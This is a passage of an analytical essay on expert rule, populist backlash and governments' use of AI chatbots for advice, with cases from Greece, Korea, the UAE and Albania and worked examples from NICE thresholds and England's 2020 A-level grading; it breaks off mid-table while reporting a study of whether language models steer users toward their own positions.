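Many critics of expert rule think that people rebelled because experts had shut them out of choices that mattered to them. Leruth and Tortola help explain how this could happen by distinguishing between trust that experts have the facts right and trust that their recommendation is in one's interest. A Greek pensioner could accept the troika's estimate of the deficit and still doubt that officials acting for the creditors had found the fairest way to close it. Presenting the choice as technical would make her angrier, because she would seem to be disputing arithmetic when she was disputing whose losses should count. The referendum that Papandreou abandoned and the one that his successors overrode both fit this explanation.

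But the experts in Greece also got important forecasts wrong. In its 2013 review of the first program, the IMF reported that it had expected output to shrink by about 5.5 percent between 2009 and 2012, but output shrank by 17 percent. Unemployment reached 25 percent in 2012, compared with a forecast of 15 percent. Greeks could see the closed shops for themselves, and Leruth and Tortola list a clash between expert claims and everyday experience among the causes of lost trust. On this view, people would have tolerated having little say if the program had worked.

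Comparing Greece with Portugal helps a little in weighing the two explanations. Portugal borrowed from the same lenders in 2011, and its voters had little more influence over the terms than Greek voters did, but its recession was much milder. In the 2015 election its three long-established governing parties still won about 70 percent of the vote between them. This suggests that excluding voters does less political damage when the results are bearable. However, this is only one comparison, and the countries also differed in other ways, including the state of their public finances and how much voters already distrusted the main parties. The fall in trust in the European Union that Scharpf recorded does not separate the two explanations either, because unemployment and outside control of national budgets grew in the same years.

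Neither explanation fits the FTC dismissals. Trump did not accuse the commissioners of failing consumers, and no large public protest called for their removal. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a campaign to install loyalists in place of independent agency leaders whom the president saw as liberal. Overturning *Humphrey's Executor* was also an aim of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. The simplest explanation is that a politician attacked bodies that constrained him. It fits the pressure on the Fed even better. A president who wants lower interest rates has a reason to remove officials who will not cut them, and economists had recommended independent central banks partly because they expected governments to behave this way.

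A politician who attacks an expert body still needs support, however, and resentment of the experts may supply it. In his history of central banking in *Cook*, Roberts recalls that President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States in 1832. Jackson disliked the Bank's independence, but he defended his veto on behalf of "the humble members of society". Many ordinary voters rallied to him, he easily won re-election, and the Bank lost its national role. So a leader who wants control can use a public grievance, and that grievance may still be real. The accountability argument in *Slaughter* similarly served Trump's interests, yet the FTC does decide what counts as "unfair", and its commissioners never face an election.

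Caputo also argues that expert government became too complicated for courts, Congress or the public to follow. For example, EPA took three years to change one number, the soot limit, and introduced the new rule with a 200-page preamble, although the law asks for a concise statement. In his view, the Supreme Court has been moving power to institutions that the justices find easier to understand and hold responsible. It gave legal questions to judges in *Loper Bright* and put the president in charge of regulators in *Slaughter*. He thinks the justices have identified a real problem but chosen a remedy that makes government less capable, and he would rather use AI to make agencies' reasoning easier to check.

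His account explains why several rulings point the same way. But it is hard to explain the Fed this way, because the justices protected it even though its decisions are among the hardest for an outsider to follow. Complexity also doesn't explain why Trump fired the two Democrats on the FTC and kept the Republicans, who did the same complicated work.

### Do populists and technocrats want the same thing?

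The political scientist Daniele Caramani argued in 2017 that populists, who claim to speak for an honest people against a corrupt elite, resemble technocrats in an important way, because both bypass political parties. The backlash can still look like a fight between the two. In a party democracy, parties represent groups with different interests and values, compete with rival programs, bargain with each other, and answer to voters for the results.

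Caramani argues that populists and technocrats both assume society has a single common interest that can be identified without political competition. Populists look for it in the will of the people, and technocrats look for it in expert analysis. Populists therefore treat opponents as enemies of the people, while technocrats treat them as mistaken. Neither gives much weight to the possibility that opponents understand the facts but want something else, so both can depoliticize a value choice.

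Italy matches the theory closely. After a government without party ministers, a movement that refused to call itself a party did very well in the next election. But Caramani described pure types, and real governments mix them. Monti depended on party votes in parliament throughout, and Syriza was a party that bargained like one once it took office. The theory also fits a cabinet of experts better than an independent agency with a narrow mandate, because party politicians wrote the agency's mandate and can change it.

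During Britain's 2016 Brexit campaign, the Conservative minister Michael Gove said that people in the country had "had enough of experts". The title of Bertsou and Caramani's study, *People Haven’t Had Enough of Experts*, contradicts him. They surveyed citizens of nine European democracies, measuring elitism, hostility to politics and support for expertise, and identified groups with technocratic, populist and party-democratic profiles. Technocratic attitudes were widespread and distinguishable from populist ones, although the two overlapped considerably.

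Populists and supporters of expert rule should overlap mainly in their hostility to politics. Someone who thinks politicians are selfish and incompetent might want either experts or the people to take over, perhaps without a firm view about which. Elitism should separate the two groups, since populists do not accept that a better-qualified few ought to rule.

The 2021 SOLID survey of 16 EU countries casts doubt on whether a separate technocratic public exists. People who wanted more expert government did not form a coherent group. Their views often went together with populist attitudes and dissatisfaction with elites, and the pattern varied considerably between countries. In both surveys, these attitudes overlap, but the results differ on whether the people who favor experts are distinct enough to count as a type. The difference depends partly on the questions in each survey and how researchers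 sort the answers, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the existence of such a group. There is stronger evidence that many Europeans who are angry with politicians would like experts to have more power.

This weakens the idea of a general revolt against expertise. It also means support for experts may be fragile, because some of it comes from disappointment with parties and could vanish once the experts disappoint people too. Monti's fall from popularity would fit that pattern, but these surveys record opinions at one moment, so they cannot show whether a bad experience of expert rule made people hostile to politics or the hostility came first. European opinion also cannot explain why six American justices ruled as they did.

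In an experiment during the 2022 energy crisis, Italians chose between invented ministers whose characteristics varied. They consistently preferred experts to politicians, and the preference was strongest among people who were younger or highly educated, or who trusted institutions. The design shows that expertise itself made people more likely to choose a candidate, but not how they would feel about an expert minister who had made an unpopular decision, such as cutting their pensions. The result also suggests that appointing experts is a poor way to win back people who have lost faith in the state, since their preference for experts was weaker.

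Voters can also hold an expert government indirectly accountable through the parties that support it. Between 2019 and 2022, a period that includes Draghi's time as Italy's prime minister, Italian voters rewarded or punished parties according to whether they had supported his government. Parties that hoped to avoid blame by supporting an expert did not entirely succeed.

It is less clear whether rule by experts makes people withdraw from politics or drives them into it. *Experts and the people* (2026) examines the growing presence of technocratic ministers in European governments alongside changes in political participation. This is more direct evidence of backlash than opinion surveys provide, because it concerns what citizens do. But governments tend to appoint technocrats in crises, which can themselves lead people to protest or abstain from voting.

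## Where do governments take advice from AI now?

AI advice is harder to trace than a technocratic minister, whom somebody appoints and whose government usually faces a vote in parliament. A few governments have announced an AI adviser by name, but much of the use is officials typing questions that nobody else sees.

Uses of AI advice differ in how close the AI comes to the decision. It may look up facts, analyze options, recommend one, or justify a decision in public. The soot limit example showed the difference between asking for an analysis of options and asking which one to choose. To look up a fact, an official might ask a chatbot what the Clean Air Act allows EPA to consider. Once EPA had settled on its limit, she might use AI to justify it by publishing a chatbot's answer to persuade people that the agency was right. A justification comes too late to change what the government does,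 but it can affect whether people still think there is a choice to argue about.

### Looking up facts and analyzing options

Much of what is known about everyday use comes from freedom of information requests. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Germany and Switzerland, collects evidence from those two countries and Britain. British civil servants had an in-house chatbot called Redbox, which could summarize documents and format material as a note for the Cabinet. In summer 2025, over 6,000 users sent it about 30,000 messages a week, or roughly five each, so the average user did not rely on it heavily. By October the government was winding Redbox down, partly because many departments could get Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Cabinet Office has switched to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI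 to give ChatGPT to 2,500 civil servants.

These numbers show who has the tools, but very few of the users' questions are public. The magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. One asked for the definition of digital inclusion, which is a simple lookup. Another asked why small and medium British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which requires analysis because the answer has to select from many causes. A minister who blames cost will choose a different policy from one who blames poor training. The government rejected broader requests for prompts as "vexatious".

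Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot, usually Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. He dictates ideas, asks for an outline and two or three more ideas, and repeats this four or five times. Yet when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. As AlgorithmWatch points out, it is hard to believe that a minister's thinking about digital policy is separate from his job. Still, no evidence connects his chatbot use to a particular decision.

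The United States publishes a much longer list, with 3,611 uses of AI by federal agencies. The agencies class 445 of these, about one in eight, as high-impact. Under White House rules issued in 2025, a use is high-impact when officials rely on the AI's output as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. That comes close to delegation, but the definition mostly covers systems that help decide individual cases, such as benefit claims. The list records systems and their purposes, so a cabinet secretary's conversation with a general chatbot would not appear in it. The rules also exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

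The inventory also excludes Congress. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, notes that Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare. Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to defend her staff after they accidentally left text generated by Claude in the summary of an amendment to a defense bill, a use that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

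### Making recommendations

On September 2, 2026, the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an AI Cabinet adviser made up of 32 specialized assistants. According to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, the assistants will analyze policies and laws, estimate their effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. They will also follow up on how officials carry out the Cabinet's decisions. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the goal was "faster and more accurate decisions".

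Accuracy is a sensible test for a forecast, because ministers can compare it with what happens later. It is much less clear how a decision to favor one region over another could be inaccurate. The announcement also omits what the assistants have recommended and how often ministers agree.

In December 2026 the UAE followed with a decree-law on AI in federal bodies, described in Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. Federal bodies may use AI in their work, including in making decisions, without amending each separate law. But AI systems may not exercise discretionary powers, which leave officials a choice, and may only support those choices with analysis and recommendations. Officials must oversee the output more closely when the risk is higher. When a decision has legal consequences for somebody, the federal body must tell that person if AI played a substantive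 part in preparing it, and the person keeps the existing rights to object and ask for a review.

The law sensibly draws its line at discretion, where most value choices arise. It also provides that using AI does not count as transferring or delegating an authority's powers. This makes clear who is legally responsible, but does not settle whether a minister who approves every recommendation has delegated the decision in practice. The duty to inform people works better for decisions about one person, such as a refused permit, than for a national policy that affects everybody. It is also uncertain whether rules for federal bodies apply to the Cabinet's own adviser.

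In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions about which companies win government contracts, a role well beyond advice. The president's decrees on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", and 39 opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul those provisions.

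The court rejected their request on October 8, 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), and the decrees remain in force. The judges held that the provisions had no normative effect for them to review, and that the lawmakers had no standing to bring such a case. They nevertheless stressed that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. In its full reasons, published on November 9, the court added that the decrees do not create a new ministry, according to Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026).

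Diella therefore keeps the title of minister without a minister's powers. The government won the case because the appointment had so little legal effect, an odd outcome for a system Rama had presented as a cure for corruption. The ruling concerned the decrees, so it doesn't show how much Diella's output influences contract awards. If officials sign whatever it proposes, its lack of legal power would matter little to a company that loses a bid.

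A more famous claim about AI recommendations rests on suspicion. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that varied widely between countries, and observers soon worked out the formula behind them. The US trade representative's office then published its reasoning. It assumed that imports fall by 4 percent when their price rises by 1 percent, and that a quarter of any tariff shows up in the price. A tariff of 10 percent would then raise prices by 2.5 percent and cut imports by 10 percent. To remove a trade deficit entirely, the tariff therefore has to be

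tariff = (imports − exports) / (4 × 0.25 × imports)

Since 4 × 0.25 is 1, the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports. The United States had a goods deficit with the European Union of about $236 billion on imports of about $606 billion, which gives 39 percent. The administration halved that and charged 20 percent.

When people asked several chatbots how to solve trade deficits, the chatbots produced the same formula the administration used for its tariffs, along with warnings that it was far too simple. AlgorithmWatch repeats the suspicion that the administration took its tariffs from such an answer but calls the example "admittedly unprovable". The match is weak evidence because anyone who wants a quick formula for eliminating every trade deficit is likely to divide the deficit by imports, so an official could have arrived at it without help. People also questioned the chatbots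 after the announcement, when they knew what they were looking for. Only the officials' prompts or testimony could settle whether they used a chatbot. Whoever wrote the formula, the political choice was to aim for balanced trade with each country separately, including some very poor ones that buy little from the United States.

### Justifying a decision: South Korea and Gemini

South Korea has the best-documented case of AI in a political dispute, because the president published a chatbot's answer himself. In October 2026 the country replaced its prosecutors' office with the Public Prosecution Office, which brings charges, and the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, which investigates. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of both to attend Cabinet meetings.

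This broke with a convention meant to keep investigations separate from politics. No prosecutor-general had attended the Cabinet in the 25 years from 2000, according to a *Chosun Ilbo* report relayed by 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026). On December 30, 2025, Lee told the heads of agencies under the ministries to attend, and an acting prosecutor-general began attending in January 2026. On October 13, as criticism grew, Lee told the Cabinet that attendance followed naturally from the Constitution and the Government Organization Act. He cited Article 11 of the act, which makes the president the supervisor of all heads of central administrative agencies, according to 문's iNews24 report *李 "수사·공소 기관장 국무회의 참석은 헌법상 당연"* (2026). Kim Ji-yong, the first chief of the new investigation agency, attended on October 20.

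The next day Lee wrote a post on X titled "I asked Gemini". It included an answer from Google's chatbot that described the case for excluding the chiefs as sophistry that denied the president's authority over the executive, and argued that keeping them out would put investigators beyond democratic control. Son (2026), in *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs*, attributed these words to Lee, while the columnist Lim Woong attributed them to the chatbot in *Stop saying these things about AI* (2026). A president who posts a chatbot's answer under his own name has presumably adopted it, but he can later distance himself from its tone.

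Opposition politicians soon put their own questions to Gemini, as *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party, the main opposition party, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and the answer was that it could make the investigators look less independent. At a parliamentary audit, his colleague Yoon Sang-hyun cited a Gemini answer that regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, of the same party, shared an answer about the risks of presidential supervision and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

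Others raised Lee's own criminal trials, which courts suspended when he became president. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, reported Gemini's answer that they should of course resume. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the smaller Reform Party, asked why the country should not simply replace the president with Gemini.

Lee replied that he had already known the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics were wrong on basic facts. His press secretary, Sung Ki-hong, denied that the president had asked AI how to govern and said that "he only checked facts on laws with the AI".

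Part of the dispute concerned checkable facts about the law. *與野, 중수청장 국무회의 배석 '공방'* (라, 2026) covers a parliamentary hearing on October 26 at which lawmakers went through the rules. Article 13 of the Government Organization Act lets officials named by law attend and speak at Cabinet meetings when necessary. Article 8 of the Cabinet's rules allows the heads of such agencies to sit in. When a lawmaker from Lee's Democratic Party asked Kim whether his attendance was illegal, he said it was not. The opposition lawmakers argued mainly that he should stay away because the public was worried.

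Lee seems to have been right on this narrow question, but the answer he posted went much further than the provisions he relied on, which permit the chiefs to attend but do not require it. Prosecutors-general had stayed away from Cabinet for decades, and earlier presidents kept their authority. Lee nevertheless insisted on October 22 that giving up his duty to supervise would violate the Constitution. That assumes he cannot supervise an agency whose head is absent from Cabinet, but the law provides another route. 곽 (2026) noted in *李대통령 또 "헌법 어기며 중수청 지휘감독 포기하란 말이냐"* that the responsible minister directs the agency, and may direct only its head.

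Critics opposed the chiefs attending Cabinet meetings because their agencies may have to investigate ministers, the ruling party or the president himself. They thought regular meetings with him would weaken the agencies' independence, or at least make them look less independent. Even a civic group friendly to the government objected, arguing that the president's legal power to supervise agencies did not make it legitimate to seat investigators in his Cabinet.

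Lee's side had serious arguments too. He promised not to direct individual cases. His supporters at the hearing argued that prosecutors had lost public trust even while staying out of Cabinet, and that earlier governments had interfered with investigations behind closed doors. An official meeting might be safer than a private phone call. Evidence could help with some of this, for example by showing whether investigators who attend Cabinet become less willing to pursue the government. But people would still have to decide how much risk to prosecutors' independence to accept for more democratic control. The US Supreme Court had divided over a similar conflict four months earlier in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which could not be resolved by looking up a provision.

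The different questions help explain the contrary answers. Lee had asked whether the chiefs could attend, while Kim Jae-won asked whether their attendance might damage trust, so both answers can be correct. But when *Chosun Ilbo* asked Gemini whether it was right to have the chiefs attend, it answered that they were in principle not among the officials who sit in. That seems to conflict with Article 8 of the Cabinet's rules, so Gemini was not fully reliable even at looking up the rules. AlgorithmWatch found a similar effect of wording in a small test, in which naming a politician from a different party sometimes reversed which policy the chatbot said the evidence favored.

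Gemini did not make the decision, since Lee had changed the practice nine months before his post and made the legal argument a week before it. His use of Gemini still fits the definition of technical framing. His office described the exchange as a check on facts, but the published answer also dismissed an argument about how much independence investigators should have. Lim doubted that the chatbot had shaped the decision, but objected that a plausible answer cannot make a political decision legitimate. He thought Lee should have answered his critics by interpreting the statutes and fairly stating the critics' best argument.

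Consulting the chatbot did not end the dispute, because Lee's opponents could question the same chatbot within minutes. Ridicule of his method drew attention away from the policy itself, as Lim complained. The chiefs' attendance at Cabinet meetings continued in a modified form. On October 27 Lee asked them to come about once a month and again denied that this had anything to do with neutrality, according to *李대통령 "중수청장 국무회의 참석, 정치적 중립과 무슨 상관이냐"* (임, 2026).

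Lee deserves some credit for openness. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom a Korean news agency interviewed about the affair, thinks people should always reveal where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) adds that a chatbot may name sources it didn't really base its answer on, so somebody has to read them. Koreans could do this because Lee's post named the laws. Americans can't check their president in the same way, since Donald Trump answered "Well, I don't want to tell you that" when reporters asked him in September 2026 how he uses AI.

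## How can advice turn a value choice into a technical one?

The answer that President Lee posted turned a dispute over how independent investigators should be into a question about what the law allows. Advice can do this in several ways, and human advisers used them long before chatbots existed. It can reword the question, choose a goal that is easy to measure, replace something hard to measure with a proxy, fix weights and thresholds, leave out options, or give one answer without stating its assumptions. Each step can be reasonable, because nobody can compare two policies without measuring something. The advice becomes technical framing when the person deciding cannot tell that it already contains a value choice.

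### Choosing between two health programs

Suppose a health minister can fund only one of two programs that cost the same. Program A would give people a total of 500 extra years of healthy life, 100 of them to the poorest group. Program B would give a total of 400 extra years, 300 of them to the poorest group.

A technical question can replace a value question before anyone calculates anything. The minister may want to know whether the poorest should come first, a question no formula can answer. An analyst might work out which program produces more healthy life and report the result as the answer to her question. A chatbot can make the same substitution in its first sentence by offering to compare how "effective" the programs are. The minister can also make it herself by using that word in her question.

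Which option is more effective depends on the goal. If the goal is as much healthy life as possible, A is better, with 500 years to B's 400. If the goal is to improve the health of the poorest, B is better, with 300 years to A's 100. König and Wenzelburger explain in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (2026) that a computer cannot learn from data which goal is right. A bank's system can learn to predict which borrowers will default because the bank knows which earlier borrowers did. Data scientists call such known outcomes the "ground truth", and politics has none where citizens disagree about what a good result is. König and Wenzelburger would still let algorithms help choose the means, as Sartori would let experts do. Yeung is more worried in *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration* (2023), because governments can use a tool that serves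 any goal to disguise a political project as a procedure. Readers can at least find the goal in a formula, but a chatbot may call an option "best" without stating the goal it used.

Analysts often cannot observe what they want to measure, so they measure something else as a proxy. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, the government checked welfare payments against people's income averaged over time. A woman who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned $1,000 every two weeks, including the weeks when she was entitled to benefits. Yeung reports that almost half a million people received unlawful debt notices. The averaging was partly a factual mistake, which better records could have fixed. But the scheme also made recipients prove that they owed nothing, and Hatipoğlu's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* treats that choice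 as political. Similarly, if a health minister asks where need is greatest, a chatbot could answer with hospital admissions, which are easy to find but would understate illness among people who seldom reach a hospital.

Even with perfect data, the minister has to decide how much a healthy year for the poorest counts. Let it count w times as much as a year for anybody else. Program A gives 400 years to other people and B gives 100, so the programs are worth

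A = 400 + 100w

B = 100 + 300w

B is worth more than A when 200w is greater than 300, that is, when w is greater than 1.5. If w is 2, for instance, B is worth 700 and A is worth 600. An adviser who adds up the years and calls A "most effective" has set w at 1 without saying so.

Setting w at 1 is a respectable choice because it values a year of healthy life equally whoever lives it, and some people would consider any other rule discriminatory. Others would give priority to people who have had less health to begin with. Evidence cannot settle that disagreement, but it can change the break-even weight of 1.5. If new research showed that B would give the poorest 350 years of healthy life, B would win once w exceeded 1.2. An adviser can therefore calculate the break-even weight as a technical matter and leave the choice of w to the minister. A chatbot may never give the weight as a number, because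 a phrase such as "better value" can imply one.

A threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no. Hatipoğlu describes a British welfare algorithm that flagged around 200,000 housing benefit claims for review, and about two-thirds of the high-risk ones proved legitimate. A stricter cut-off would probably have spared more honest claimants but missed more fraud and error. How to balance those harms is a value choice. Chatbots can also set thresholds when they call a cost "affordable" or a risk "negligible".

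The list of options also matters. Suppose program C would give 480 healthy years, 200 of them to the poorest, but an official drops it because it would need a new law. C would be the best choice for anyone whose w is between 1.2 and 1.8. Without it, those people must pick between two programs they like less, and they may not know C existed. A formula ranks only the options someone enters, and a chatbot that offers two or three ideas leaves out the rest.

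The minister may receive only a conclusion. An analyst's spreadsheet might list its assumptions, but an aide who condenses it into one line for the Cabinet will probably leave them out. A chatbot can produce that line without a spreadsheet. This makes the advice harder to challenge, because a critic can open a spreadsheet, find w and change it, but a chatbot's reply may not come from any fixed w. She would have to infer one by asking about many pairs of programs, and rewording the question could change the result.

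### NICE and the price of a healthy year

NICE, the body that appraised Herceptin, has made such comparisons routine for England's National Health Service (NHS). It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how well they live. One QALY is a year in perfect health. Suppose a drug costs £50,000 more than current care and gives a patient two extra years at 0.8 of full health. That is 1.6 QALYs, at £31,250 each. For two decades NICE's normal limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so it would probably have turned this drug down.

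NICE had no explicit threshold when it began work in 1999. *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2025) explains that NICE adopted that range in 2004 because it reflected patterns in its committees' past decisions. The threshold therefore turned earlier value judgments into a rule for later ones, although it looks like the result of a calculation.

When the NHS moves money to new drugs, other patients lose health. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) estimates that producing a QALY elsewhere in the NHS costs about £13,000, so spending £30,000 to gain one QALY from a new drug takes about 2.3 QALYs from other patients. Those patients may never know what they lost, whereas the patients who want the drug can campaign for it.

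The economists argue that if the main purpose of the NHS is to improve the population's health, the threshold must reflect what the NHS gives up. The £13,000 estimate is a technical matter, though a disputed one, but treating population health as the main purpose is a value choice. NICE has never followed that purpose alone. For ultra-rare diseases, it accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, citing the difficulty of developing medicines for very small groups. This means paying up to ten times as much for the same gain in health.

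NICE did not claim that science could settle such matters. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to give their views on moral and ethical issues, according to *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* (Haslam, 2016). In 2014 the council considered how to weigh efficiency against fairness, and NICE reported that the council stressed values such as dignity and collective responsibility. Such values are hard to translate into a w. In 2021 NICE held workshops at which 28 people discussed how to balance total health gains against health inequality, which is the choice between programs A and B. NICE chose the council's questions and NICE's board received the reports, so the council's role was advisory.

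Charlton and Weale (2021) argue in *Exorcising the positivist ghost in the priority-setting machine* that the term "social value judgement" was too simple and left NICE without the language to explain its decisions. They would prefer to describe NICE's work as public reasoning about coherent principles. A body that treats values as one more input to a formula can still leave people wondering why it decided as it did.

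The council did not end the argument over cancer drugs. In October 2010, after campaigns by charities and press coverage of individual patients, the government created the Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs the NHS did not routinely provide. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015) found that the fund had cost £968 million by March 2015 and had approved more than 74,000 patients. In the last two years of that period, 51 percent of patients received drugs that NICE had appraised and not recommended. No other disease had such a fund, so ministers were in effect giving cancer patients a higher weight (w) than patients with the same capacity to benefit, without saying how much higher. The fund overspent its 2014–15 budget by 48 percent, which left less money for other services. Nobody had collected the data to show whether the patients did better. In 2015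 NHS England proposed that the fund should support promising drugs only until NICE had decided on them.

Ten years later, on December 1, 2025, the government announced that it would raise the threshold itself to a range of £25,000 to £35,000, which would include the imaginary drug at £31,250. The increase accompanied a deal with the United States on medicine prices. NICE (2025) expected to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of around 70. The government also decided to take the power to set the threshold in order to increase "democratic control and accountability".

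In the consultation that followed, 76 percent of the 203 responses opposed removing NICE's duty to consult on changes that ministers ordered, and many people warned of political interference. The Department of Health and Social Care replied in *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) that the threshold was "a matter of public policy" for the elected government. NICE would keep control of its other methods and of its decisions on individual drugs. The new rules took effect in March 2026.

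The government was right that the threshold contains a value choice, and voters can remove ministers more easily than NICE's board. In that sense, the government openly repoliticized the decision. But it was more open about who would decide than about why £25,000 to £35,000 was the right range. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object that the evidence pointed to a lower figure. They ask why analysts should carefully estimate a drug's costs and benefits if ministers then compare the result with a number that came out of trade negotiations. BMJ Group (2026) reports that by July 2026 the department had not published its assessment of the deal's wider costs.

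Researchers and industry have since argued with headline numbers that also leave out assumptions, and each number counts only one side of the deal's effects. The analysis that BMJ Group describes estimated that the deal could cause 229,000 deaths by 2036 unless the NHS receives extra money, because it would divert about £45 billion from other care. A critique, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, points out that this figure includes no health benefits from the medicines. It applies the same method to recent pay rises for resident doctors, who are still in training, and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, which it presents as a reason to distrust the method and not as a real estimate. Marshall (2026) reports a drug industry estimate that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold.

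Even the choice of a quality-of-life scale can benefit some patients at the expense of others. NICE has adopted new scores based on asking thousands of people how good or bad different states of health would be. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) warns on behalf of the drug industry that the change could restrict access to some medicines that improve patients' lives without extending them.

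### The A-level grades of 2020

Many English students take A-level exams at about 18, and universities use the results to select applicants. On March 18, 2020, the government canceled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

The teachers' generous grades would have raised the share of A* and A grades, the two highest, from 25.2 percent in 2019 to 37.7 percent. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the resulting dilemma. A grade that was too low could stop a student from moving on, which was a reason for leniency. But a large overall rise in grades would be unfair to students from the years before and after, who would compete with this group for places and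 jobs, and would make grades less useful to universities.

How to weigh these students' interests against each other was a value choice. The education secretary largely made it on March 31, when he directed Ofqual to keep the grade distribution, as far as possible, similar to previous years'. Within that limit, Ofqual gave students the benefit of the doubt where it could.

Ofqual's model predicted how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject, using the school's past results adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. The exam boards then assigned those grades in the order teachers had ranked the students. If the model predicted two A* grades in a class of 30 and the teacher had awarded five, the top two students kept theirs and the next three got lower grades. Judging students partly by the results of earlier students at their school was a reasonable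 way to correct generous grading, but it could badly misjudge an exceptional student at a school with poor results.

Ofqual put more weight on teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past entries as well as current ones. This was statistically sound because nobody can reliably predict the results of a very small group. But teachers' grades were usually higher, so the threshold favored students in small classes, which are more common in private schools.

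Ofqual also had to decide what counted as accurate. It tested the model on 2019 results and found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model predicted more than 90 percent of students' results to within one grade. But an error of one grade can lose a student a university place. Each student received a single letter grade, with no indication of how uncertain it was.

The results came out on August 13. Schools Week (2020), an education newspaper, reported that 58.7 percent of the teachers' grades had stayed the same, about 39 percent had gone down and 2 percent had gone up. The final share of A* and A grades was 27.6 percent, much closer to the 2019 figure than to the teachers' estimates.

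In the same newspaper, Carr reported that the grades of poorer pupils had fallen by a larger margin. Ofqual replied that it had found no evidence of bias. Its *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reported that adjustments were similar overall but varied across the grade range. Better-off students lost more of their A* and A grades, while poorer students lost more at lower grades. Whether the model looked fair to poorer students therefore depended partly on which grades one compared.

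Students protested, and on August 17 the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Students instead received their teacher's grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. Later that month Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. But the algorithm had largely done what his education secretary had asked by keeping the year's results close to earlier ones. Johnson was blaming a formula for the effects of his own government's value choice.

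Ofqual had made that choice openly. It consulted the public on the aims of the system, and 89 percent of respondents agreed with them, while 54 percent supported giving more weight to statistics than to teachers' grades. But respondents were judging general principles before anyone knew which students would lose by them. Students could see their own losses on August 13, after the model had assigned their grades.

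The reversal was a value choice too. It protected the students of 2020 from losing a grade because of their school's past results, but it put the students of 2019 at a disadvantage, since they had sat their exams under the stricter standard and might compete with the 2020 students for the same courses and jobs.

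## Do AI advisers carry political values into their advice?

Ofqual published its method, so critics could find the rule that favored small classes. Researchers cannot look inside a language model to see how much weight it gives to equality or low inflation, so they have to infer this from its answers, usually by asking the same question many times, changing one detail and checking whether the advice changes.

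### Whose side does the advice take?

In November 2026, five Amazon researchers reported such an experiment with six language models in *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026). They used 220 questions with no agreed answer. Fifty concerned public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The others covered moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI.

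For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing answers and made the model choose between them six times. They treated its usual choice as its own position. They then started new conversations with the model. In some, the user asked only for the strongest argument for one of the answers. In others, she said that someone had asked her the question, that she leaned toward one answer, and that she wanted help thinking it through. In the rest, she faced the decision herself. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4 without being told which model had written it.

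Suppose a positive score means that the reply supports the model's own side. Let s₁ be the score when the user already leans that way, and s₂ the score when she leans the other way. Then

model's pull = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

user's pull = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

A model that always agrees with the user scores 4 with users who lean one way and −4 with users who lean the other, so the user's pull is 4 and the model's pull is 0. On student debt, xAI's Grok 4.6 opened every reply with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Two of those replies, one to each kind of user, scored 4 each, so the model's pull was 4 and the user's pull was 0.

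When the researchers asked only for an argument, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength, and the user's pull averaged 3.87. The models differed sharply once the user wanted help thinking a policy question through:

| Model | Model's pull | User's pull | Replies with no verdict | Critical replies that stated the model's own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
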